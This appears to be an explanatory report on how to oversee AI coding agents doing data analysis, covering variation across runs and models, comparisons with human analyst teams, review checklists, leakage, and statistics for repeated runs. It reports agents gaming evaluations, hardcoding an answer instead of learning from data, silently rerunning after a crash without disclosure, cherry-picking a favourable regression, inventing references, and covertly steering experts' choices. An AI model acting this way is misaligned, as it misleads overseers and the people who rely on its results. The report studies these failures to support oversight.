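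When agents have the original materials, their overall accuracy changes little from run to run. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) had two agents reproduce results from 54 papers three times each. Claude Code's average accuracy across tasks ranged from 92.6% to 94.5% between runs, and Codex's ranged from 58.4% to 65.3%. Because these are averages, an agent could still have succeeded at a given task in one run and failed it in another.

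### How agents compare with 164 human teams

Huang and colleagues call any systematic difference from the human results an AI "error", even if the agent did nothing wrong. Under their agreement with the stock exchange, they could not send the trading data to OpenAI, so they gave GPT-5.2 the human teams' instructions and a description of the data. GPT-5.2 then wrote Python code that ran on a local computer, and revised it only when it failed or left out results.

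Their main finding is that GPT-5.2's estimates were less dispersed than the human ones, but that on complex questions they were also shifted to a different place. The estimates that the runs and teams actually reported give this only partial support:

| Yearly trend (%) in | GPT-5.2 median | Human median | GPT-5.2 IQR | Human IQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.2 | −1.1 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
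| Realized spread | −0.2 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| Clients' share of volume | −3.7 | −3.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Realized spread for clients | −0.8 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Clients' use of market orders | 0.5 | 0.0 | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| Trading revenue of clients | 1.0 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 21.4 |

GPT-5.2's IQR was smaller on three questions, the same on one and larger on two. The difference is clearer in the range that holds the middle 80% of estimates, which was narrower for GPT-5.2 on five of the six questions. The medians differed by at most about one percentage point, which is small compared with the disagreement among the human teams on the complex questions.

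The stronger evidence comes from a second analysis, in which Huang and colleagues replaced each reported estimate with the one from the closest specification in a fixed set. This let them trace differences to particular analysis choices. The set came from the original paper on the human teams and included 1,440 specifications for market efficiency. After the replacement, GPT-5.2's estimates had a smaller IQR than the human teams' on all six questions, and its median for market efficiency was +3.5%, compared with −4.8% for the human teams. But the replacement made some human estimates far more extreme than the ones the teams had reported, possibly because the teams had adjusted their methods to avoid absurd results. The contrast between agents and humans is therefore probably smaller than this analysis suggests.

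A tenth of the GPT-5.2 runs estimated that clients' use of market orders rose by 120% a year or more, while most human teams found almost no change. These large estimates look more like mistakes than the results of alternative methods. O'Donovan suggests separating clear mistakes, such as wrong units, from defensible choices that few humans make. Without that separation, it is hard to know how much of the spread in the agents' estimates a careful code review would remove.

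GPT-5.2 also made a narrower set of choices than the human teams. For market efficiency, all 158 runs fitted a trend line, compared with 36% of the teams. Only two runs used daily data and none treated outliers, whereas about a third of the teams did each. GPT-5.2 never had access to the data, so it could not see any outliers, and an agent with normal access might behave differently.

Some of this narrowness was an improvement. Most human teams averaged the relative change from one period to the next. Huang and colleagues show that doing this with daily data and scaling the result up to a year can bias the trend badly. On the fixed menu, this method produced human estimates below −100,000% a year. GPT-5.2 avoided the problem because it never used relative changes. In *AI "Errors"*, a summary on his website, Menkveld (2026) calls this a “benevolent type of AI error”.

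### Differences within a model and between models

The 164 human teams differed in training, skill and taste, while the 158 runs of one model differed only because of the model's randomness. O'Donovan points out that the runs' lower dispersion may therefore be partly mechanical. A fairer human comparison would be one researcher analysing the same data again on another day, which none of the four studies includes.

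The pilot allows a rough estimate of how much of the variation in agents' choices comes from the choice of model. To measure market efficiency, 87 of the 100 Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, and all 50 Opus agents used the variance ratio. When a share p of agents choose one of two options, the variance is p(1 − p). Overall, 58% of the agents used autocorrelation, so the total variance is 0.58 × 0.42, or about 0.244. The variance within Sonnet is 0.87 × 0.13, or about 0.113, and within Opus it is zero, so the average weighted by number of agents is about 0.075. About 69% of the total variance is therefore between the two models. Someone who ran only Opus would have concluded that agents all measure efficiency the same way.

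Gao and Xiao found significant differences between Sonnet and Opus on all six questions. They also ran 35 Codex agents to check whether the results depended on one company's models. The Codex and Claude agents had the same median for the quoted spread, −6.2% a year, and similar medians for volatility, +2.9% for Codex and +3.1% for Claude. But 34 of the 35 Codex agents measured volume in shares, so the IQR of their volume estimates was only 1.7 points. The one that used dollars found a rise of 5.8%, close to what the Claude agents that used dollars found. The two companies' agents differed mostly in which measure they chose, and much less in their results when they chose the same one.

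Runs of the same model can also differ. In the study by Huang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 measured volume in euros in 80 runs and in contracts in 78. It used the variance ratio in 71% of runs and autocorrelation in 29%. Older OpenAI models made broadly similar choices, so including another model from the same company may not add much variety.

The immigration study doesn't clearly fit either pattern. Alizadeh and colleagues measured the similarity of two statistical models by dividing the number of choices they share by the number that appear in either. The median similarity was 0.70 between two Codex models, 0.45 between two Claude Code models, and 0.55 between one of each. A Claude Code model was typically more similar to a Codex model than to another Claude Code model. However, these comparisons include models from the same run, and Claude Code fits many alternative models in each run, so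 the low similarity may partly reflect how thoroughly it checks its results.

The evidence suggests that how much answers vary between runs of one model, and how much between models, depends on the analytic choice. Rerunning a model reveals the choices it makes differently from run to run, but if it makes the same choice every time, only a different model will reveal an alternative. Cui and Alexander recommend using models from at least two providers, which seems sensible because a second provider costs much less than a second team of analysts.

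### When the spread reverses a conclusion

A conclusion can hold even when the estimates vary widely. The agents in the pilot disagreed almost as much about price impact as about volume, with an IQR of 10.34 points. But the median was −10.31%, so the upper quartile cannot be higher than +0.03%, and at least about three quarters of the agents must have found that price impact fell. Their disagreement about how fast it fell matters much more to someone who needs the size of the effect than to someone who only needs its direction.

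Market efficiency had an IQR less than a quarter as large, but its median was almost exactly zero, so the agents probably split about evenly on whether the measure rose or fell. Agreement on the direction of a result depends on how far the estimates are from zero relative to their spread.

Opposite signs can also be harmless. Most of Cui and Alexander's slopes were too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so slightly positive and slightly negative slopes supported the same conclusion. The disagreement about volume is more serious because each group of agents answered consistently, but the two groups' answers point in opposite directions. More data would not reconcile them, so someone has to decide whether the question is about money or shares.

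In the immigration study, Claude Code runs with broadly similar estimates sometimes reached different conclusions, even under the neutral prompt. An overseer who repeats an analysis therefore needs to compare both the estimates and the conclusions.

### What all the runs leave out

All 150 agents in the pilot estimated the yearly change by fitting a trend line with ordinary least squares. None averaged relative changes, although 58% of the human teams in the finance project did so for market efficiency. The spread among the agents' answers therefore doesn't measure how much the choice between these methods affects the results.

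More runs would be unlikely to turn up another method. If each run had a 2% chance of using one, the chance of seeing none in 150 runs would be 0.98<sup>150</sup>, or about 5%. The true chance for these models and instructions is therefore probably below 2%. Using a model from another company might not help either, since all 158 GPT-5.2 runs also fitted a trend line.

Gao and Xiao suggest that their instructions may have encouraged this, because they asked for an average change per year in percentage points. That explanation is less convincing for the study by Huang and colleagues, whose model received the same project materials as the human teams. Most of those teams still chose relative changes. The tendency probably comes at least partly from the models.

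Fitting more models does not guarantee a wider range of analyses. Claude Code fitted about three times as many models as the human teams on the immigration question, but only two of its 20 runs included Eastern European countries, compared with a quarter of the teams. A quarter of the teams used models that group respondents by country and year, but only one Claude Code run and no Codex run did. The agents did plan some checks that no human plan mentioned. For example, 90% of Claude Code's plans proposed repeating the analysis with each country left out in turn.

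A method shared across runs can be a good one, as the trend line may have been for daily data, but agreement between runs cannot show whether it is. In both finance studies, the missing method was noticed only because 164 human teams had already worked on such questions. An overseer with a new dataset has no such record to consult.

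## Reviewing a single run, and what reviewers miss

The overseer has the record of at least one run and can review it by comparing the analysis with the request, the code with the data, and the report with the code's output. A careful reviewer can catch many mistakes this way, but some serious mistakes still result in a report that reads perfectly well.

### What to ask for, and in what order to check it

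The research institute Ai2 interviewed 17 scientists about using agents. According to Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, anyone who hands an analysis to an agent needs to know which methods it used, which files it accessed and whether the results reproduce. The agent's report alone isn't enough to check this, so a reviewer also needs the exact request, the data file, the code, the intermediate outputs (such as the number of rows left after each cleaning step) and the transcript, the full log of what the agent wrote, ran and read back.

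| Step | What to check | Question | Problems it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request | Which exact quantity would answer it? | Wrong estimand, leading instructions |
| 2 | Data file and its version | Is it the right file, and what do its columns and codes mean? | Wrong or outdated data, misread missing values |
| 3 | Code, executed again | Does it produce every number in the report? | Invented numbers, results from a different script |
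| 4 | Code and intermediate outputs, read closely | Who is in the sample, and what goes into the model? | Wrong sample, leakage, departures from the plan |
| 5 | Transcript | What else did the agent try, and what did it do after errors? | Discarded results, shortcuts, undisclosed fixes |
| 6 | Report | Does the conclusion follow from the numbers? | Reversed direction, unsupported causal claims |

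Checking the question and the data first saves work, because even flawless code is useless if it estimates the wrong quantity or reads the wrong file. It makes sense to rerun the code before reading it closely, because rerunning takes little effort and shows whether the code produces the reported results. The reviewer reads the conclusion last so that persuasive writing does not influence how they read the code.

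Transcripts may be the hardest item to get. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that developers had released code for 83% of them, but had released the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. An overseer who commissions an analysis can avoid this problem by asking for the transcript before the run starts.

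### The question and the data

Before looking at the agent's answer, the reviewer should write down the quantity that would answer the question. The retail manager might write "how much more sales grew in the new-layout shops than in the old-layout shops". She would then notice that the agent's +1.00 compares this month's sales, not sales growth.

The reviewer should also read the exact request, including any standing instructions that the agent's user did not write. An instruction to select favorable results, like the one Alizadeh and colleagues tested, may mainly affect the verdict, so a reviewer who saw only the code and estimates could easily miss it.

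*Skill-based Agentic Evaluation for Real-time Data Science Tasks* (2026) describes an agent that made several errors in one answer while setting up a prediction of failed payments. It picked the wrong version of a financial dataset, predicted a measure of utilization instead of failed payments, and relied on a transaction type that does not exist in the data. It also kept the column "lastPaymentFailedAt", which would have caused leakage.

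Leakage means that a model learns from information that would not be available when it makes real predictions. Suppose the column holds the date of each customer's most recent failed payment, and the company exported the file in June. A model can then "predict" May's failures by checking for dates in May. It will seem very accurate on the old data but be of little use in July for predicting August's failures, because the column cannot yet contain August dates.

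*LeakBench* (2026), a test of agents that build clinical prediction models, checks for leakage in two ways. It checks that the training and testing records do not overlap, and that every input would have been available at the time of the prediction. A short script can confirm the first. Confirming the second requires someone who knows when each column gets its value, which the code usually doesn't show.

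### The code and the transcript

If rerunning the saved code does not give the reported numbers, the agent may have invented them or used a different script. If the numbers match, the code can still do the wrong thing. In one case from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), an agent was asked to learn from data how to solve a class of equations. It found a way to write down the answer directly, so it submitted code that fitted no model and never read the training data. Rerunning this code would give the same result every time, so a reviewer would find the problem only by reading it.

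The transcript can also show how the agent arrived at its main result. In a log quoted in *Inference after coding agents* (2026), an agent estimated the same regression for six survey questions about welfare, then chose one because "it has the clearest negative estimate". A reviewer who checked only the code for that final regression might find nothing wrong.

Transcripts can be very long, but AI models can do some of the reading. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) had models from three companies audit five runs in which agents were known to have gamed their evaluation. For each finding, the auditor had to record where it appeared in the log, what the agent did, a direct quote of the agent's reasoning, the relevant code and how serious the problem was. All three models flagged the gaming in all five runs, and the researchers judged all 15 reports accurate. The researchers also agreed with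 the auditor's verdict in 15 reports sampled from the main experiments. These results are encouraging, but there were only five known cases, and the instructions listed the types of cheating to look for.

AI auditors may be less dependable on ordinary scientific code. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), an auditor saw the code and a description of each coding task, but not the tests that decided whether the code was correct. The researchers read 20 of its warnings about code that had passed those tests. Some pointed to real differences between the code and the description, while others came from contradictions in the task or from weak tests. The researchers could not establish which warnings identified real defects, so an overseer who uses an AI auditor will still need someone who can judge its warnings.

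### What reviewers find in finished analyses

Methodological mistakes seem to be common. SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026) summarizes a study, published in October 2026, of agents' solutions to 220 data science tasks. It reports that most solutions had at least one failure, such as leakage or improper validation, even when they came from stronger models or more elaborate agent software. SnipVote is a news digest with AI-written summaries. It gives no percentages, so "most" could mean anything from just over half to nearly all.

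The study also found that solutions with leakage tended to have higher reported accuracy. This is expected, since leakage gives the model part of the answer. An overseer who generates several solutions and keeps the one with the highest reported accuracy is therefore more likely to end up with one that has leakage.

*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (Keane, 2026) describes what goes wrong in much more detail. The research team had Claude Sonnet 4.6 work with public data on patients who received injections for an eye disease that damages central vision. The agent only proposed research questions in nine runs, planned and carried out an analysis of three outcomes in another nine, and carried out a detailed plan from the team in the last nine. The team compared the code and results with those of a published study.

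The agents copied numbers from their logs into their reports accurately in nearly all runs. Most of the errors were in the code that produced the numbers, so a reviewer who only compared the report with the log would have missed them. In one exception, the script crashed, and the agent fixed the problem, reran the analysis and reported the new results without disclosing this. The saved script could not have produced the numbers in that report.

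Agents' code sometimes departed from a good plan. One of the two best plans excluded the number of injections from the statistical model, but the code included it. In the reference analysis, the rate of reaching good vision was 1.434 times as high for every five extra letters an eye could read on a chart at the start. With injections in the model, this hazard ratio was only 1.329. Agents often included injections even when they were given the team's own plan, which excluded them and explained why. Of the eight completed runs with that plan, four had hazard ratios between 1.22 and 1.26, and the other four were close to the reference value. Keane recommends checking the model formula in the code instead of trusting the plan.

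In one run, a mistake made the model look better than it was. The agent split the patients' follow-up periods into 83,088 rows, compared with 35,949 in the reference analysis. This raised the concordance, a measure of how well the model ranks patients by how soon they reach the outcome, from 0.749 to 0.867. Reviewers should ask for intermediate outputs such as the row count, because the mistake can't be detected from the concordance alone.

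The same run reported that eyes with better initial vision kept good vision for a shorter time. The agent called this paradoxical and offered an explanation, but an error in its code had caused the result. An eye specialist would probably have been suspicious, but a manager might have found the explanation convincing.

Of the 17 written summaries, eight were fully satisfactory, seven had one minor issue, and two had clinically meaningful errors. One was the summary with the reversed result. The other concluded that aflibercept was better than the alternative drug at restoring good vision, although the published study had found no difference between them.

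The published study was an imperfect standard, so some of the agents' departures from it may have been reasonable. When Keane's team tested the study's models, several key variables violated an assumption of the method, and the study's code did not account for two eyes belonging to the same patient. The experiment also used only one AI model and one dataset, which humans had already cleaned.

None of the original runs tested the method's assumptions. When the team later asked for these tests, the agents performed them in 17 of 18 runs. An overseer can therefore prevent some of these omissions by listing the required checks in the request.

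### Human decisions during the analysis

People can also review the work while the agents are still doing it. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, compared two versions of an automated research system on four datasets about health and population. In one version, agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 did everything, including writing the code to prepare the data and estimate the models. In the other, that code was fixed, and a person had to approve the research question, the argument for interpreting the result as causal, and the final publication.

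Three experts judged the output of 100 runs of each version, without being told which version it came from. They found critical failures in 72 of the fully automated runs and 16 of the others, and assigned each failed run to its most serious problem:

| Most serious problem | Agents alone | Human decisions and fixed code |
|---|---|---|
| The data could not answer the question | 17 | 4 |
| Error in processing data or running code | 1 | 1 |
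| Unsound causal argument | 15 | 5 |
| Invented references or facts | 21 | 3 |
| Text that did not match the results | 18 | 3 |
| Total | 72 | 16 |

The title credits human attention, but the fixed code may deserve as much of the credit. Zhu and colleagues tested the two changes separately, with 20 runs for each combination:

| | No human decisions | Human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Agents write the code | 70% failed | 45% failed |
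| Fixed code | 35% failed | 20% failed |

Human decisions prevented five failures in 20 runs when agents wrote the code, and three when the code was fixed. These samples are too small to show how much those decisions contributed.

The counting rule also favored the version with human decisions. Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a success if a person refused to approve a flawed analysis, because the flaw did not reach publication. That is reasonable for a journal trying to avoid publishing mistakes, but it leaves someone who needs an answer without one. With human decisions, 35 of the 100 runs lacked a credible causal argument, and at least 19 of those did not count as failures. With agents alone, 69 runs lacked one, so the improvement is still large, but closer to a halving than to the headline fourfold reduction.

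One of the refusals shows why a human decision can help. The agents tried to estimate whether a rural health insurance scheme in China had reduced inflammation by comparing rural and urban residents before and after it began. A standard test showed that the two groups were already changing differently before the scheme, so the comparison could not isolate the scheme's effect. The AI reviewers had this result, but at first they understated the problem and treated restricting the sample as a possible fix. Later rounds of review treated the problem as more serious, and the person in charge declined to approve the study.

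Only one failure in each version had data processing or code as its main problem, which seems at odds with the many coding errors that Keane found. The reviewers may have looked for different things. Keane's team examined the code of runs whose numbers differed from a known reference. The experts in the other experiment judged whether the question was feasible, whether the causal argument was credible and whether the report was consistent with its estimates. An analysis with the wrong patients in its sample could meet all three criteria.

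### Experts tend to adopt the agent's choices

Human sign-off is a useful check only if the person's judgment is at least partly independent of the agent's. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomized trial that casts doubt on that independence. Herdağdelen was in the Anthropic Fellows Program, and Joren and Tamkin work at Anthropic. In the trial, 50 practitioners of causal inference received data from a fictional farming cooperative and worked with Claude Code to recommend whether it should expand or end an advisory program for farms.

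The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible options. For example, participants could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield relative to operating costs (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). Without the participants' knowledge, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor for each decision. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted its position (KIberblick, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, 2026).

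Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance if the agent had no influence. Even participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed. Writing down one's own choices before consulting the agent is still sensible, but this result suggests it offers only limited protection.

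The effect on the final recommendation is less certain. Favoring a randomly chosen recommendation raised the agent's chance of choosing it by 17 percentage points, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.069). But the agent's preferences on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. If this exploratory result is right, the choice of measure and method largely settled the recommendation, so the agent did not need to argue for it.

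Afterwards, 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. An overseer who asks the analyst to explain a choice may therefore get a sensible explanation without learning that it came from the agent.

Both options in this trial were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, and some participants may have found its arguments convincing. Working with the agent may even have prevented mistakes. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. That comparison may not have been randomized, but a large drop in errors is plausible.

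The trial had only 50 participants, and KIberblick reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 had started. The trial also tested people who worked alongside an agent, and a reviewer who receives a finished run might behave differently. That reviewer doesn't face the agent's arguments live, but still sees its choices and the reasons for them in the report.

The larger problem for human sign-off is that many people may use the same model. Suppose two analysts each follow the agent's preference 86% of the time, and both agents prefer the same option. The analysts will choose the same option in 0.86² + 0.14², or about 76%, of cases, even if experts working without an agent would be evenly split and so agree only half the time. A regulator who received both analyses might take their agreement as independent confirmation. It would be better for one reviewer to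 choose between the options using only the request and the data description, before seeing any of the agent's work.

Expertise might help reviewers find errors even if it does not protect them from the agent's preferences. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) reports on 20 professionals who used an agent for a data science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often completed less, because they broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output.

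Reviewers may also overlook choices because the agent made them. Anthropic found that users make about 70% of the planning decisions in Claude Code sessions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. This division is often harmless in software development, but in data analysis a detail of the code, such as how it handles shop D, can change the answer. Nesta, a British innovation charity that tested Claude as an analyst, warns of "invisible and confident decisions" that are too often wrong.

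### Errors and defensible choices

A reviewer who finds a questionable line of code has to decide whether it is an error or a defensible choice. A good test is whether the line contradicts something settled independently of the analysis, such as the request, the data's documentation or a plan approved in advance. By this test, misreading the immigration survey's code for a missing income is an error, but how to handle respondents with missing incomes is a choice. Including the number of injections was an error in the runs that had the team's plan, because the plan ruled it out. Without a plan, statisticians might disagree about it.

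Review can remove errors, but not disagreements that come from defensible choices. After a perfect review, some of the agents that studied trading volume would still report a rise, measured in dollars, and others a fall, measured in shares. Review also did little to separate the opposing conclusions in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), where an AI review passed 86% of the agents' reports and a majority of human experts passed 78%. If a reviewer insists on changing a defensible choice, the new result will reflect the reviewer's preference instead of the agent's. It is more useful to keep the choice, record it and test how much it affects the result.

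An error shared across runs can be harder to notice than a disagreement between them. When Keane's agents wrote their own plans, seven of the nine runs included 5,794 eyes for the first outcome, while the reference analysis included 5,978. The code in those seven runs left out the other 184 because it selected eyes with a strict inequality (such as "less than" instead of "less than or equal to"). A majority vote among the runs would have chosen the wrong number.

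The mistake hardly affected the hazard ratio for initial vision. Five of the seven runs reported a ratio of 1.075 per letter, or about 1.44 per five letters (1.075<sup>5</sup>), close to the reference value of 1.434. The request did not specify how to treat the boundary, so the strict inequality was arguably a defensible reading. With the team's detailed plan, seven of the eight completed runs found all 5,978 eyes. But a reviewer who had seen only the earlier runs, all seven of which gave the same count, would have had little reason to ask about the boundary.

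## Repeating the question and tracing disagreement to a decision

The overseer has to give the same question to fresh agents and compare their answers to see which choices vary between runs. The comparison works much better if the overseer decides a few things before the first run and keeps every result.

### Setting up the runs

The overseer should choose the estimand, the quantity to be estimated, before repeating the question. Otherwise, agents that agree can seem to disagree. If the risk of a red card rose from 1% to 2%, one agent could report an increase of one percentage point and another could report that the odds doubled, and both would be right. An overseer who doesn't yet know which quantity matters can use a few exploratory runs to see the candidates, but should report those runs separately and restart the count after choosing.

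The verdict rule belongs in the request too, and ideally one script applies it to every run's estimates. Agents often don't set a rule. In the immigration study by Alizadeh and colleagues, none of the 20 Codex plans under the neutral prompt had a section stating one. A loose rule also makes false positives more likely. When the researchers told Codex to look for favorable results, five of 20 runs counted the hypothesis as supported if either of two immigration measures had a significantly negative effect, up from one run under the neutral prompt. Two independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, have a 9.75% chance of producing at least one.

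Each run needs a new session and its own folder, because agents that can reach earlier outputs may copy them, as Gao and Xiao found. Isolation can't stop a model from repeating a published answer from its training data, which is mainly a danger with well-known datasets. In pilot runs by Bertran and colleagues, some agents reported known findings about the soccer referee data without analyzing it.

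The runs should come from at least two providers' models, but the overseer should not treat agreement between them as independent confirmation. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents that ran on the same model. With correlation ρ, n agents provide about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so ten such agents provide about as much as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4 independent ones.

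Models from different companies also tend to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Legal questions, which have an answer key, are a cleaner test. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. An overseer who settles a disagreement between runs by majority vote may therefore discard the better answer.

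Failed runs should stay in the count. Bertran and colleagues excluded a third of their 4,946 runs because an AI auditor found invented results, the wrong estimand or no measure of uncertainty. Under the neutral prompt, the exclusions removed 5% of the runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 but 29% of those by Claude Haiku 4.5, so the remaining runs overrepresent Sonnet's habits. A method that often crashes on the data would disappear from the results in the same way. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), a paper on evaluating agents, warns that leaving out failed attempts selects runs by their outcome and can bias the estimated variance. It therefore reports results with and without them.

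The final report should have one row for each run, with the model, the estimate, its standard error, the verdict and the main choices. If a run failed, its row should include the reason.

### How many runs to pay for

Suppose 20% of an agent's runs would reach a different conclusion from the rest. The probability that none of n runs reaches that conclusion is 0.8<sup>n</sup>, which is 11% for ten runs and 4% for 14.

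| Runs | Chance of missing a conclusion that 20% of runs reach | Chance of missing one that 10% of runs reach | Upper bound on disagreement if all runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 59% | 45% |
| 10 | 11% | 35% | 26% |
| 14 | 4% | 23% | 19% |
| 29 | 0.2% | 5% | 10% |
| 59 | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 5% |

The last column applies when all n runs agree. It gives the 95% upper bound on the disagreement rate, which is the rate u at which n runs would all agree only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − u)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05 for ten runs gives u = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/10</sup>, or 26%. So even if ten runs all agree, about a quarter of future runs could still disagree.

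Minority conclusions of this size do occur, such as the two supportive verdicts among the 20 neutral-prompt Claude Code runs on immigration.

The runs can be cheap. In the study by Miao and colleagues, a run in which the agent tried 100 specifications took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so 14 runs would cost about $24 and 59 would cost about $99. Most of the effort goes into reading the code and working out why the answers differ. Fourteen runs seem a reasonable minimum for a decision that matters, but the table covers only one model with one request. Running each of two models 14 times is usually more informative than running one model 28 times.

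An overseer who wants to know whether two models or two prompts really give different results needs another calculation, which *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* bases on the intraclass correlation, ρ. This is the share of the variance in single-run scores that comes from real differences between setups. Making each setup's average score 80% reliable takes 4(1 − ρ)/ρ runs per setup, which is four runs if ρ is 0.5 and 16 if it is 0.2.

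### Averaging does not reduce sampling error

Averaging the estimates from 14 runs does not justify reporting a smaller margin of error, because every run uses the same data. If the sample happens to contain unusually healthy patients, all 14 estimates will reflect this, and so will their average.

Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies*, work out what averaging can achieve. Let s be the standard error of each estimate, τ the standard deviation between analysts that comes from their choices, and K the number of analyses. The standard error of the average is then:

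- √((s² + τ²) / K) if each analysis uses separate data, as in an ordinary meta-analysis
- √(s² + τ² / K) if they all use the same data

With s = 0.15, τ = 0.10 and 100 analyses, the first formula gives 0.018 and the second gives 0.150. Only the uncertainty from analysts' choices shrinks as K grows. The second formula assumes that chance features of the data affect every estimate identically. Analysts who drop different rows use slightly different samples, so the formula may overstate the error a little, which is safer than understating it.

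The same limit applies to tests of coding ability. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 16 models attempt 99 programming problems five times under each of two prompts. Most of the uncertainty about how well a model would do on new problems came from testing it on only 99. For the median model, unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14%. Zhou and colleagues used a low temperature, and repetition might help more at a higher one. They recommend a pilot of two or three runs to measure how much of the uncertainty repetition could remove. For a data analysis, such a pilot gives a first idea of the spread but will often miss a conclusion that only a minority of runs reach.

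### Twelve runs, two answers

Suppose a hospital wants to know how a new booking system changed waiting times. It gives the question to an agent 12 times without specifying when the wait begins. In the invented figures below, each estimate is the change in waiting time in days, with a standard error of 0.3.

| Runs | Wait starts at | Canceled appointments | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Referral | Excluded | +1.8 |
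| 4 | Referral | Included | +2.2 |
| 2 | Booking | Excluded | −1.2 |
| 2 | Booking | Included | −0.8 |

The mean of the 12 estimates is 1.0. Treating the runs as separate studies would give it a standard error of 0.3/√12, or 0.09, and a 95% interval from 0.83 to 1.17, which contains none of the estimates. The formula for shared data gives a standard error of about 0.5. This better reflects the uncertainty, but the interval is still centered on an increase that neither definition produces.

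It is more useful to ask where the variance comes from. The squared distances of the four estimates from the mean are 0.64, 1.44, 4.84 and 3.24. Weighted by the number of runs, the total variance is:

(4 × 0.64 + 4 × 1.44 + 2 × 4.84 + 2 × 3.24) / 12 = 2.04

The eight runs that count from referral average 2.0, which is 1 above the overall mean. The four that count from booking average −1.0, which is 2 below it. The variance between the two groups is:

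(8 × 1² + 4 × 2²) / 12 = 2.00

The starting point therefore explains 2.00/2.04, or 98%, of the variance. The treatment of canceled appointments accounts for the remaining 0.04.

The hospital should report both answers. The wait rose by about 2 days when counted from referral (95% interval 1.4 to 2.6) and fell by about 1 day when counted from booking (0.4 to 1.6). If both figures cover the same patients, they also imply that the time from referral to booking grew by about 3 days, which none of the runs reported. Someone at the hospital has to choose which wait matters for the decision. The eight-to-four split among the runs doesn't help with that choice, because it shows which definition the agent tends to use, not which one suits the decision.

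Before relying on this explanation, the overseer should test it by changing only the line that sets the starting point in one run's code and executing the code again. If +1.8 turns into −1.2, the definition caused the difference. If the estimate barely moves, some other choice must have differed between the two groups.

### Recovering forks from the code

The fork in the hospital example is easy to spot in a table, but real scripts may run to hundreds of lines and use different names for the same step. Listing the forks before estimating anything can help, but the list can miss many of them. When Bertran and colleagues sorted 1,120 choices from the soccer runs into 21 categories, a third fitted none of the categories.

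Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, build the list from the code instead. They applied their system, which uses Claude models, to 204 of the soccer analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 19 scripts from the original human teams. It works in four steps:

1. **Extract the decisions.** A model assigns every line of the script either to an analytical decision or to a category such as loading files or drawing plots. If it skips any lines, the system rejects the result and asks again. The model also divides the written report into claims and matches them to the decisions.
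2. **Merge equivalent decisions.** Two decisions count as the same option if swapping them would not change what the analysis does. When in doubt, the system keeps them apart, because a wrong merge would create agreement that does not exist.
3. **Group the options into forks.** The model considers whether one competent analyst could do both things in a single script. If so, the options belong to different forks. If not, they are rivals at the same fork. As a check, the system separates any two supposed rivals that appear together in two or more scripts, leaving aside declared robustness checks.
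4. **Link each fork to its source lines.** Every option keeps a record of the code and sentences it came from, so a reviewer can open a fork and read the lines behind it.

The system reduced 3,946 decisions to 777 options at 317 forks. It cost $804, or about $3.60 per analysis, which is more than some runs cost to produce.

Comparing the code with the written report can reveal silent decisions, which are choices in the code that the report does not mention. They made up 7 to 9% of all decisions, or one or two in a typical analysis of about 18. Reports also mention some decisions without describing them well enough to reconstruct. From the text alone, the system could recover only about 64% of the decisions in the agents' reports and 53% of those in the human teams' reports. An overseer who reads only the report therefore cannot see many of the agent's choices.

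Most of the 317 forks appeared in only a few scripts. To find the contested ones, Balaji and colleagues calculated each fork's effective number of options, which is 1 divided by the sum of the options' squared shares. Two options with half of the runs each give 1 / (0.5² + 0.5²) = 2, while a 90–10 split gives only 1.2. The hospital's split of eight to four gives 1.8. They classed 17 forks as pivotal because at least a quarter of the analyses reached each one and it had more than 1.5 effective options, counting not reaching the fork as an option.

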